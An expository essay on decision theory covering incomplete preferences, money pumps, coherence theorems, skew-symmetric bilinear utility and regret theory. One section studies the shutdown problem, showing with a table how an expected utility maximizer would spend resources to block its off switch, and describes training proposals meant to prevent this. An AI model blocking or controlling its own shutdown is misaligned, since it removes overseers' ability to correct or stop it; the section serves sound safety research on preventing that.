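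Petersen calls this process trammelling and shows that it has a limit, even for an agent that keeps discovering options it had never considered. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. However many choices it makes, at least one option in each class remains available to it. For example, if no amount of money would make the agent prefer an egg to an album or an album to an egg, it can always choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

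Wentworth and David Lorell argue that there is another pressure towards completeness, because an agent with preferential gaps does worse than it could and would gain by committing in advance to act as if the gaps were closed. Wentworth pictures the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function. The subagents would make trades that benefit them all, and a single agent with the same preferences would make an equivalent commitment. He says he has not worked through the mathematics of this last step.

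A small example shows how such a commitment could work. An agent wants apples and bananas but has no rate of exchange between them. It prefers one bundle to another only if it contains more of one fruit and no less of the other. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability: 10 apples for 1 banana, or 10 bananas for 1 apple. It prefers neither trade to refusing. But if it commits to accepting whichever offer comes, it can expect to gain

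0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

apples, and the same number of bananas. If it compares lotteries by how much of each fruit it can expect, it prefers this commitment to refusing both offers. Once it has made the commitment, it trades as if an apple were worth about as much as a banana.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley replies in part that money pumps give an agent no reason to complete its preferences if designers can train it to choose resolutely, whether or not resolute choice is rational. He also rejects Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that an agent without a preference keeps what it has, since his agents choose at random and some menus have no obvious default. These replies deal with losses better than with missed gains. In the fruit example, an agent that accepted offers at random would expect to gain only 2.25 of each fruit, so it would still do better to commit.

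A more direct answer questions how the agent compares lotteries. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The commitment fails this test because the agent prefers neither trade to refusing. The paper also proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete and the set of options is rich enough. An agent with preferential gaps can therefore use the principle to reject the commitment, but may have to give up independence as well as completeness.

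Petersen's rule excludes only the plan of refusing both offers. The agent may still plan to accept both, only the apples or only the bananas. Wentworth objects that once the agent has picked a plan, it will behave as if it had complete preferences. If it accepts only the apples, for example, it acts as if one apple were worth more than ten bananas. Petersen replies that the agent did not prefer this plan to the others and might choose differently if it faced the same choice again. Both points matter for forecasting, because the agent can be predictable after it picks a plan even if nobody could have predicted which plan it would pick.

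### Independence

An agent with the Allais preferences described earlier prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. To exploit it, someone can give it a ticket that pays nothing if a coin lands heads and gives it a 90% chance of $5 million if the coin lands tails. The ticket also includes a free right to swap that gamble for a certain $1 million if the coin lands tails.

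```
Offer 1: pay $1,000 to give up the right to swap
├─ accept: 45% chance of $5m, minus $1,000
└─ refuse: toss the coin
   ├─ heads: nothing
   └─ tails: go to offer 2
      Offer 2: swap the gamble for a certain $1m
      ├─ accept: $1m
      └─ refuse: 90% chance of $5m
```

A sophisticated agent knows that it would accept offer 2, because at that point it prefers the certain million. Refusing offer 1 would therefore give it a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, and if $1,000 is too little to reverse that preference, it pays for offer 1. But it could have had the same 45% chance for free by refusing both offers, so it ends up $1,000 poorer than it would have been, whatever happens.

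A resolute agent refuses both. Before the coin toss, it likes the 45% chance of $5 million best, so it plans to keep the gamble and carries out that plan if the coin lands tails. Writers on AI alignment call a similar way of choosing "updatelessness". The resolute agent gives up more than an agent with preferential gaps does under Thornley's policy, because after tails it has to turn down a certain $1 million that it would rather have, considering only what it can still get.

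Some violations of independence come from caring about how a decision is made. A commenter on Thornley's post imagines a parent with one gift and two children, who would rather toss a coin than pick a child. After the first toss, the parent may want to toss again for the same reason, and so might never hand over the gift. A parent who resolves to accept the first result avoids the problem.

### Continuity

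Someone violates continuity if she would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get two euros instead of one. She presumably still prefers €1.99 to €1, so she prefers a certain €1.99 to any gamble between €2 and death. If she holds such a gamble, she will pay one cent to get rid of it, whether the risk of death is one in ten or one in a trillion.

Gustafsson calls this argument almost a money pump. The agent will pay the same fee even as the risk it removes becomes arbitrarily small. She gets that reduction in risk in return, so her loss is not certain. At worst she is open to quasi-exploitation, meaning that she will make a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small chance of some benefit. No one has found a money pump that guarantees a loss to every agent that violates continuity.

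It is also not obvious that anyone could profit from an AI system that gives infinite weight to some outcome. If a stranger promised to bring that outcome about for £100, the system would still have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more towards the outcome.

The coherence argument's first premise is therefore unsupported for continuity. This weakens the forecast only to a limited extent, because an agent that satisfies the other three axioms can still be represented by a list of utilities instead of a single one. The agent compares options by the first utility on the list and uses the next only to break ties. It is not representable as a utility maximizer in the sense defined earlier, but much of its behaviour may look the same.

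### Are there coherence theorems?

Yudkowsky and others have cited theorems to argue that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid losses. Thornley examined these theorems and concluded that none shows that an agent must be representable as a utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies.

Savage's theorem is similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that it derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Unlike Dutch book arguments, it doesn't concern losses. According to those arguments, an agent will accept some set of bets that together guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. But they constrain only the agent's beliefs, so an agent whose beliefs satisfy every axiom may still have a preferential gap between, say, an egg and an album.

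The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relied on, comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. The proof represents each policy as a list of utilities, one for each set of circumstances, and treats these lists as points in space. A flat surface then separates the available policies from any that would dominate the chosen one, and the tilt of this surface gives the probabilities. But the proof requires a utility for every result, and an agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function to provide them, so the theorem does not apply to it.

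Several commenters thought that Thornley's title overstated his case. One compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. If a coherence theorem is any result that derives a property of an agent from principles of sensible choice, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is one. Thornley replied that people may use the label as they like, but rightly added that the coherence argument needs a theorem linking dominated strategies to the lack of a utility function.

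Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. He would use the classic money pump against cyclic preferences, and if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump. This would establish transitivity and completeness, so he could then apply the complete class theorem. Thornley replied that his own policy blocks the second kind of swap. He added that an agent can violate transitivity without having cyclic preferences, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but having a preferential gap between A and C.

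Another commenter proposed a pump for this last agent. The agent first chooses between A and C. If it takes C, it can pay a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and take A at the start, even if A cost a penny. It might have taken C if no swaps were on offer, so it seems to pay for having fewer options. Thornley found this behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but the agent does not end up with anything worse than it could have had. He also said he had become less convinced that an AI system would know in advance what trades it would face, and conceded that the pump seems to work without that knowledge.

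Gustafsson's book does not solve this problem, because his arguments for the other three axioms, except the money pump against strict cycles, assume completeness. Suppose, for example, that an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but has a preferential gap between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent violates independence, but its preferences do not compel it to pay $1,000 at the first offer in the independence pump.

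One commenter suggested a weaker theorem might hold without completeness. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might act as if it picked a utility function at random from a set before each game and maximized it. It would prefer A to B only if every function in the set ranked A higher. Thornley thought this roughly matched an existing theorem. Someone who knew the whole set could then predict the agent's choices only where all the functions agreed.

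### Preferential gaps and the off switch

Some researchers want AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that the systems will not resist being switched off. *What's hard about the shutdown problem* argues that the behaviour they want already implies a preferential gap. The system should not spend resources to press its shutdown button or prevent others from pressing it, but it should still work for better results whether or not the button is pressed. Improving the results in one case should therefore not make it prefer that case, which is how the sweetening test identifies a preferential gap.

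An agent with complete preferences can easily lose such neutrality. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to control the button whenever it prefers one result to the other. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists these conditions, which include transitivity, a weakened form of independence and choice by backward induction.

*The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier post by Thornley, compares leaving the button alone with spending resources to block it, which leaves the system with fewer resources for its task.

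| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if shut down early | Utility if shut down late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximizer blocks the button, even though leaving it alone gives a better result whether shutdown comes early or late. An agent that compares the actions separately for each shutdown time, and does not care how likely each time is, leaves the button alone.

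Thornley proposes to train systems to have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Designers would reduce a system's reward if it kept choosing the same length, and keep it from remembering its earlier choices, so that it had to choose at random. He and his coauthors found that this worked well in simple agents trained by reinforcement learning. But such a system might be reckless. If stealing earned more money than working, it might steal even though its operators would probably shut it down for it. Thornley accepts this risk because the operators could then switch the system off and retrain it.

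Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that AI assistants should allow for preferential gaps in the people they serve. An assistant that learns a person's preferences by observing her choices may force her to choose between options she cannot compare. She may then choose at random and later reverse her choice, which can make her appear irrational and give the assistant less reason to defer to her. The paper therefore models her with several utility functions, so that the assistant can learn that she prefers neither option.

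For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues drop continuity. An instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the assistant's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can make up for evading it. This exposes the assistant to quasi-exploitation, though not to a sure loss. The assistant might give up a fixed amount of useful work to make an already tiny chance of disobedience slightly smaller.

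## Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

A resolute agent with cyclic preferences can keep its money only if it can settle on a plan, which is difficult when every option is worse than some other. Such an agent can use skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility theory to choose. The theory assigns a number to each pair of options instead of to each option, and it drops two of the four standard axioms, transitivity and independence.

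Germain Kreweras, a French mathematician, proposed the idea in 1961 in a paper on making sense of intransitive preferences, and applied it to voting in 1965. Peter Fishburn, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, independently found axioms for it in 1982 and developed it for the rest of the decade. He offered it as a theory of how reasonable people may choose, not just a description of their mistakes. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988), he conceded that he was in the minority in denying that rationality requires transitivity.

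### A number for each pair of options

The theory describes an agent's preferences by a function φ of two lotteries. The agent prefers p to q if φ(p,q) is positive, prefers q to p if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. The function must meet two conditions.

Skew-symmetry means that swapping the two lotteries changes only the sign:

φ(q,p) = −φ(p,q).

It follows that φ(p,p) = 0. Bilinearity means that φ averages over mixtures in either position. For the first position,

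φ(λp + (1−λ)r, q) = λφ(p,q) + (1−λ)φ(r,q),

and the same holds for the second. The values for pairs of sure outcomes therefore fix all the others. To find φ(p,q), draw one outcome from p and, independently, one from q, and average φ over all the pairs that could come up.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example with 100 delegates who must agree on a national budget. They prefer proposal A to proposal B by 70 to 30, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 55 to 45. Suppose an agent acts for the delegates and sets its φ(x, y) to the number who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x.

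| φ(row, column) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can also compare mixtures. An even mixture of A and C scores ½ × 40 + ½ × (−10) = 15 against B, so the agent prefers the mixture to B.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the expected utility of p. The difference is positive exactly when p has the higher expected utility. Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, gives a test for this case: for every three lotteries,

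φ(p,q) + φ(q,r) + φ(r,p) = 0.

If φ is a difference of utilities, each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. In the budget example the sum is 40 + 10 + 10 = 60. Every cycle fails the test because its three terms are all positive and so cannot add up to zero.

We can recover the numbers from the agent's choices, much as we could recover the utility of the lake weekend. When the agent chooses between B and a mixture that gives A with probability λ and C otherwise, it is indifferent if 40λ = 10(1−λ), which gives λ = 0.2. An observer who finds that indifference point can infer that φ(A,B) is four times φ(B,C). The unit is arbitrary, so 4, 1 and 1 would describe the same preferences as 40, 10 and 10, but zero is fixed because it marks indifference.

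The theory also makes predictions that an observer could check. The agent is indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and B. Given the previous result, no φ describes the agent unless it is also indifferent between A and a mixture with a 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of C.

### The axioms

Fishburn derives φ from three axioms.

1. Continuity. If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, it is indifferent between q and some mixture of p and r.
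2. Convexity, which is a kind of dominance condition. If the agent prefers p to q and likes p at least as much as r, it prefers p to every mixture of q and r. The same holds in reverse if p is worse. If the agent is indifferent between p and both of the others, it is indifferent between p and any mixture of them.
3. Symmetry. Suppose the agent prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r. Then q lies halfway between them, and any indifference among mixtures of the three must survive when p and r trade places.

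An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some skew-symmetric bilinear φ represents them.

Symmetry is the hardest of the three to defend, and Fishburn himself gives a counterexample. A person is indifferent between nothing and an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. She is also indifferent between a 50% chance of winning $2,000 (otherwise nothing) and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000. Symmetry then requires her to be indifferent between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 (otherwise nothing) and a gamble with an 80% chance of losing $1,000 and a 20% chance of winning $2,000. But she might well be indifferent only if the second gamble has a 70% chance of losing and a 30% chance of winning.

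Fishburn shows that when an agent's preferences over three options form a cycle, continuity and convexity already imply symmetry for those options and their mixtures. So an agent with the budget preferences needs to satisfy only these two milder axioms.

The theory keeps the standard axioms of continuity and completeness, the latter only because Fishburn defines indifference as the absence of a preference in either direction. It therefore treats a preferential gap as indifference. It allows some intransitive indifference, but Fishburn did not design it for vague judgments, such as those of someone who cannot say whether an even chance of $1,000 is worth $366 or $367. *Bilinear utility and a threshold structure for nontransitive preferences* (1990) later generalizes the theory, relaxing skew-symmetry to allow such imprecision.

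Independence fails in the budget example. The agent prefers B to C, so independence requires it to prefer an even mixture of A and B to an even mixture of A and C. But

φ(½A + ½B, ½A + ½C) = ¼(0 − 10 − 40 + 10) = −10,

so it prefers the mixture with C. The −40 comes from the case where the first lottery gives B and the second gives A. Adding A to both sides creates new comparisons, and B does badly in them.

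Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) point out in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that an SSB agent that satisfies independence is an expected utility maximizer, so its preferences cannot be intransitive. Intransitive preferences that satisfy independence need a different representation, which the paper builds from groups of utility functions. Restoring transitivity alone is possible and gives weighted linear utility, in which φ(p,q) = u(p)w(q) − u(q)w(p) for some utility function u and a second function w that weights the lotteries.

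Giving up independence lets the theory accommodate the Allais preferences. Let φ($5m, $1m) = 1, φ($1m, $0) = 10 and φ($5m, $0) = 13. A certain $1 million then scores

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1

against a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent takes the sure million. A 45% chance of $5 million scores

0.225 × 1 + 0.225 × 13 − 0.275 × 10 = 0.4

against a 50% chance of $1 million, so here the agent goes for the larger prize. Expected utility would require φ($5m, $0) to be 11, the sum of the two smaller steps. The extra 2 makes the contrast between $5 million and nothing count for more than its parts, an idea that regret theory, a closely related model, explains by how people feel about what they gave up.

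### The maximal lottery

The budget agent prefers C to A, A to B and B to C, so it has no satisfactory choice among the three proposals. Fishburn thought that critics who consider only these three options lack imagination, because the agent may also consider lotteries over them. A lottery is maximal if the agent prefers no other available lottery to it.

Let p give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. By bilinearity, p is maximal if φ(p,A), φ(p,B) and φ(p,C) are all at least zero, because no mixture of the proposals can then do better against p than the proposals do. The average of these three numbers, weighted by a, b and c, is φ(p,p), which is zero. If none of the numbers is negative and their average is zero, each one that carries any weight must itself be zero. All three proposals carry weight, because a mixture of only two would be worse than the better of them. So

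φ(p,A) = −40b + 10c = 0

φ(p,B) = 40a − 10c = 0

φ(p,C) = −10a + 10b = 0.

The third equation gives a = b, and the second gives c = 4a. Since the probabilities add to 1, the maximal lottery is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. Each proposal's share is proportional to φ between the other two. C gets the largest share because A beats B heavily and C beats A only narrowly, so a mixture needs much more C than B to avoid losing to A.

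The delegates in this example could implement the mixture without using chance, by funding the three proposals in those proportions. Education would then receive 25% of the budget, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%.

A maximal lottery exists if the menu is closed and convex. A menu is closed if it contains every lottery that its members approach as a limit, and convex if it contains every mixture of its members. To see why these conditions suffice, imagine a game in which two players each pick a lottery from the menu without seeing the other's choice. If the first picks p and the second picks q, the second pays the first φ(p,q). By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, this game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a lottery that secures her at least v whatever the second picks, and the second has one that limits his payment to at most v whatever the first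 picks.

Skew-symmetry puts the two players in identical positions. They choose from the same menu, and φ(q,p) = −φ(p,q), so each can secure whatever the other can. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, v = −v, and so v is zero. The first player's lottery p therefore satisfies φ(p,q) ≥ 0 for every q on the menu, which makes it maximal. The three proposals alone are like rock, paper and scissors, where every move can be beaten but a suitable mixture never loses on average. Some methods for training language models on people's comparisons aim at the equilibrium of a similar game.

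This result requires neither φ nor symmetry. As Brandl and Brandt note, Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that continuous and convex preferences, transitive or not, have a maximal option on every closed, bounded and convex menu.

### Consistent choice without transitivity

Economists often defend transitivity by arguing that choices from different menus would be inconsistent without it. Brandl and Brandt test this defence with two conditions that Amartya Sen made standard. In both, choosing an option means finding it acceptable, so an agent can choose several from one menu. Under contraction, an agent that chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when other options are removed. Under expansion, an agent that chooses an option from each of two menus also chooses it when the menus are combined.

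Cyclic preferences violate contraction on a menu of unmixed proposals. If the budget agent chose A from A, B and C, contraction would require it to choose A when only A and C are available, but it prefers C to A. The same problem would arise if it chose B or C, because it prefers some other proposal to each of them.

The maximal lottery avoids this problem. It contains some of each proposal, so it isn't on the menu of mixtures of A and C, and contraction doesn't constrain the agent's choice there. When the lottery remains available, the agent still chooses it. Brandl and Brandt's delegates also have a fourth proposal, D. The maximal lottery scores 65 against D, so the delegates choose the same mixture whether or not D is on the menu.

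Brandl and Brandt prove that this holds generally on convex menus. A way of choosing satisfies contraction and expansion if and only if it selects the maximal options of some continuous and convex preference relation, and that relation may contain cycles. In Sen's original setting, with finite menus and no mixing, the relation had to be free of cycles. They conclude that demanding transitivity has little justification once agents can mix.

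The theorem assumes that an agent offered two lotteries and all their mixtures will either choose one of the two outright or find every option acceptable. This excludes a parent who would rather toss a coin than choose between two children. The theorem also assumes that the agent's choices vary continuously with the menu.

A believer in transitivity can also demand more than Sen's two conditions, as Brandl and Brandt acknowledge. One stronger condition requires an agent that accepts two options on a small menu to accept both or neither when the menu grows. The budget agent violates this condition. It accepts every option when offered only A, the maximal lottery and mixtures of the two, but once B and C are available, it accepts the maximal lottery and rejects A. However, the stronger condition and contraction together imply transitivity, so the stronger condition will persuade few people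 who doubt transitivity. The theorem refutes the claim that agents with cyclic preferences cannot choose consistently at all, but it does not show that they meet every reasonable standard of consistency.

### When the agent cannot mix

The existence result doesn't help an agent that must choose a single option without randomizing. If a city can build only one bridge and its council refuses to draw lots, it has no maximal option when its preferences form a cycle. An expected utility maximizer never has this problem. A mixture cannot have higher expected utility than its best component, so some sure outcome is always among the best, as Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) observe in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*. They also prove that an SSB agent has a sure outcome as its only maximal lottery exactly when it prefers that outcome to every other sure outcome. The agent therefore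 has to randomize only when it has no such favourite.

Even if the agent can draw lots, it may prefer another option to the one it draws. In the budget example, the draw gives C two times in three, and the agent prefers B to C. Fishburn claims only that the lottery is the best choice before the draw. The theory gives a resolute agent with cyclic preferences the plan it lacked, but the agent still has to keep to that plan after the draw.

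Dividing a resource avoids the random draw, but then bilinearity becomes a strong assumption about the world. Brandl and Brandt point out that bilinearity excludes diminishing returns and any interaction between departments. If a hospital programme achieves nothing on half its funding, then half the funding is not worth half as much as all of it.

### A choice without a ranking

Many uses of preferences require a ranking. A committee may want a shortlist, or a second choice in case the first is unavailable. The budget agent cannot provide either for A, B and C, and if it compares the options two at a time, the winner depends on the order. If it compares A with B first and then the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with C and A, it chooses B. Whoever sets the order therefore decides the result. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) count this agenda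 manipulation among the penalties of intransitive choice, along with money pumps and the failure of pairwise choices to extend to larger menus. SSB theory deals with the problem of larger menus if mixing is possible. It prevents agenda manipulation only if the agent sees the whole menu before it chooses.

The maximal lottery is also best only in a weak sense. Since φ(p,A), φ(p,B) and φ(p,C) are all zero, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and every other lottery over A, B and C. Fishburn remarks that the lottery is therefore minimal as well as maximal, meaning that the agent considers no alternative better or worse than it. The agent would not object if someone replaced the lottery with B. Its only reason to avoid B is that it would then prefer A.

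This can waste resources. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) gives an example in which three people with equal budgets buy chances of getting one of three indivisible objects, a, b or c. One of them, who has SSB preferences, ends up with an even chance of b or c and is indifferent between that and every other lottery. The other two like a best and c least, but each holds a 25% chance of c. Nothing in the market leads the first person to take c for certain, although she would be no worse off by her own preferences and the others could then replace their chances of c with chances of b.

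Becker and colleagues prove that for these preferences no assignment both uses up all such gains and avoids envy. They recover the usual result, that some assignment does both, by requiring each agent to prefer its maximal lotteries to all others. Expected utility maximizers meet that requirement automatically, but the budget agent does not.

### Can a reason to choose depend on the pair?

The deepest disagreement is about φ itself. A utility is assigned to a single option, whereas the 40 in φ(A,B) is assigned to A and B together. A critic can object that what makes A worth choosing is something about A, which doesn't change when the alternative is C instead of B. If the alternative matters to the agent, the critic says, it belongs in the description of the outcome, which for Gustafsson covers everything the agent cares about. The cycle then disappears, as it did in Broome's mountaineering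 example. If the alternative doesn't matter, each option should have its own score, and φ should be the difference between the scores. The critic concludes that SSB utility is unnecessary in both cases.

The defence is that people can compare options without caring about the comparison for its own sake. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. He described each partner's intelligence, looks and wealth, and the partners ranked as follows on each trait.

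| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | first | third | second |
| y | second | first | third |
| z | third | second | first |

All seventeen students with cyclic preferences preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would have produced about eight cycles in each direction. May proposed that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. They need not have felt anything about the partner they turned down. The criteria stayed the same, but different ones favoured the winner in each pair.

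That shows the cycles were systematic, but not that the students' rule was a good one. Counting criteria ignores how much better one partner is than another. If the students had valued each attribute and added up the differences, the total for x against y would have been x's score minus y's score, and no cycle could have arisen. A cycle of this kind requires the importance of a difference to be out of proportion to its size, and the defender has to explain why it should be.

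Fishburn's best example of cyclic preferences concerns pay rises. Someone prefers a 90% chance of a 6% rise to a 72% chance of an 8% rise, and the 72% chance of 8% to a 61% chance of 10%, because in each case two extra points are not worth the added risk. But she prefers the 61% chance of 10% to the 90% chance of 6%, because four extra points are worth the risk. An SSB function fits these preferences if it assigns 1.2 to a difference of two points between rises, 3 to four points, 6 to six, 8 to eight and 9.8 to ten. The values for the three preferences are then about 0.16, 0.05 and 0.14. If the rises were certain, she would always choose the larger one.

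Fishburn finds this pattern reasonable, and many people who have weighed job offers will recognize it. But it is odd for four extra points to count two and a half times as much as two, when they are only twice as many. A critic can say that she underrates small differences when she sees them one at a time, and would correct herself if she saw all three offers together. A defender can reply that small differences are often not worth attention, and that seeing all three offers together doesn't tell her which two of her preferences to keep. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists, though not all, consider violations of transitivity irrational. Becker and colleagues quote a 1991 remark in which Fishburn granted that transitivity was convenient, but said he had long ago stopped seeing why it should be a cornerstone of the theory.

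The defence is stronger when the agent acts for several people. In the budget example, 45 of the 70 delegates who prefer A to B also prefer C to A, and the other delegates who prefer C to A rank A last. These votes don't reflect a single score for A, and nobody has made a mistake. Requiring a transitive result also has a drawback. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a voting rule always produces a transitive ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair using only the voters' preferences between those two options, then one voter dictates the result. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity, allow mixtures, and show that exactly one rule then meets Arrow's other conditions and treats all voters equally. That rule adds up the voters' φ functions, as the budget agent does.

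Their theorem also requires each voter to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome, regardless of how much better it is. A voter who ranks the proposals transitively can therefore have cyclic preferences over lotteries between them.

It is less clear that an individual may treat her own criteria as voters. *The voting paradox … with a single voter* (Butler and Blavatskyy 2019) applies this analogy to choices between lotteries. Delegates have separate interests that a fair procedure must respect, but intelligence, looks and wealth have no claim to equal treatment. A person who lets them outvote one another may be avoiding a decision about how much each matters to her. If she has tried to decide and found no rate of exchange between them, a preferential gap may describe her better than a strict preference for whichever option wins on more criteria.

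## Regret theory

Regret theory gives a psychological reason why the value of an option might depend on the alternative. After a choice, people often find out what they would have got by choosing differently, and they may expect to care about that. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published the theory in 1982, and David Bell independently published a similar one that year. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* treats regret as something people care about besides money, so a person may accept a lower return to avoid it.

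### Regret and rejoicing

The theory describes options as acts, which specify what the agent gets in each possible state of the world, such as each result of a horse race. Two different acts can be the same lottery if they pay the same prizes with the same probabilities but in different states.

Suppose an agent chooses act f over act g, and state s occurs. The agent gets f(s) and would have got g(s). It rejoices if f(s) is better and feels regret if f(s) is worse. According to the theory, the agent prefers f to g when

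Σ p(s) Q(u(f(s)) − u(g(s))) > 0,

where the sum runs over the states and p(s) is the probability of state s. The function u gives the utility of each outcome considered on its own, and Q turns a difference in utility into an amount of rejoicing or regret. Q has three properties:

- It is increasing, so a bigger difference produces a stronger feeling.
- It is skew-symmetric: Q(−z) = −Q(z). The regret at getting x instead of y is as strong as the rejoicing at getting y instead of x.
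- It is convex for gains, so one large difference counts for more than two smaller ones that add up to it. Economists call this regret aversion.

Without the last property, Q could be a straight line. The sum would then be proportional to the expected utility of f minus that of g, and the agent would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

### A cycle among identical lotteries

Let Q(z) = z³, let utility equal the amount paid, and let three states be equally likely.

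| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A pays 1 less than B in the first state, 1 less in the second and 2 more in the third. The cubes of these differences are −1, −1 and 8, which average 2, so the agent prefers A to B. Across the same three states, B pays 1 less, 2 more and 1 less than C, and C pays 2 more, 1 less and 1 less than A. The cubes are again −1, −1 and 8 in some order, so the agent also prefers B to C and C to A.

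Yet A, B and C are the same lottery, an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3, so the cycle comes entirely from how the payoffs line up across the states. In each comparison, the preferred act pays 2 more in one state and 1 less in each of the other two, and cubing these differences makes the one large gain outweigh the two small losses. An agent that counted states, as May's students seem to have counted criteria, would have the opposite cycle, because B pays more than A in two of the three states.

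If a separate draw decided each act's payoff, the cycle would disappear. Getting 3 when the other act pays 1 would be as likely as getting 1 when the other pays 3, so rejoicing and regret would cancel and the agent would be indifferent. In general, when the draws are separate, the agent averages Q(u(x) − u(y)) over the possible pairs of outcomes, which is SSB utility with φ(x,y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)). Regret theory for independent lotteries is thus a special case of SSB theory. It is narrower because the agent always prefers the sure outcome with the higher u, so sure outcomes never form a cycle. The budget agent therefore cannot be a regret agent. Independent lotteries can still form cycles, as in Fishburn's pay-rise example.

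Regret theory can also accommodate the Allais preferences. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 5 and 6, and Q(z) = z^1.43 for gains, then the values of φ are almost exactly the 1, 10 and 13 that produced those preferences in the SSB theory. The SSB calculations assumed independent draws, and the agent preferred a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million by 0.4.

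Now suppose that one draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides both gambles. Tickets 1 to 45 pay $5 million under the first gamble, and tickets 1 to 50 pay $1 million under the second. The comparison becomes

0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.05,

and the agent prefers the 50% chance of $1 million. Neither lottery has changed, but the agent no longer has the Allais preferences. Expected utility theory leaves no room for such a reversal, so an experimenter can test regret theory by rearranging which tickets win.

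### Transitive regret

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) proved in *Transitive regret* that an agent that cares about regret and avoids cycles in its preferences must maximize expected utility.

The proof is short if the agent adds up its regrets as above. Let ψ(x,y) be the rejoicing at getting x instead of y, whatever its exact form, with ψ(y,x) = −ψ(x,y). Take any three outcomes and three equally likely states.

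| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | x | y | z |
| Y | z | x | y |
| Z | y | z | x |

When the agent compares X with Y, the total is ψ(x,z) + ψ(y,x) + ψ(z,y). Comparing Y with Z gives the same three terms in a different order, and so does comparing Z with X. If the total is positive, the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it is negative, the cycle runs the other way. A transitive agent must therefore have a total of zero for every three outcomes, which means that

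ψ(x,z) = ψ(x,y) + ψ(y,z).

Now fix z and define u(x) as ψ(x,z). It follows that ψ(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), so the agent maximizes expected utility.

The theorem also covers agents that combine their regrets in some way other than simple addition, for example by giving extra weight to unlikely ones, so simple addition is not what causes the intransitivity. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) concludes that intransitivity is built into the model.

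The theorem requires completeness, which the original paper left out of one step. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) showed that this step fails without it. In one counterexample, the agent likes an act at least as much as another only if the two pay the same in every state. This agent is transitive because it has almost no preferences, not even for more money over less. *Errata* (Bikhchandani and Segal) restated the step with completeness and a requirement that the agent prefer an act that pays more in some states and less in none. It also assumed a form of continuity so strong that the step followed immediately. *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2024) showed that a weaker form is enough.

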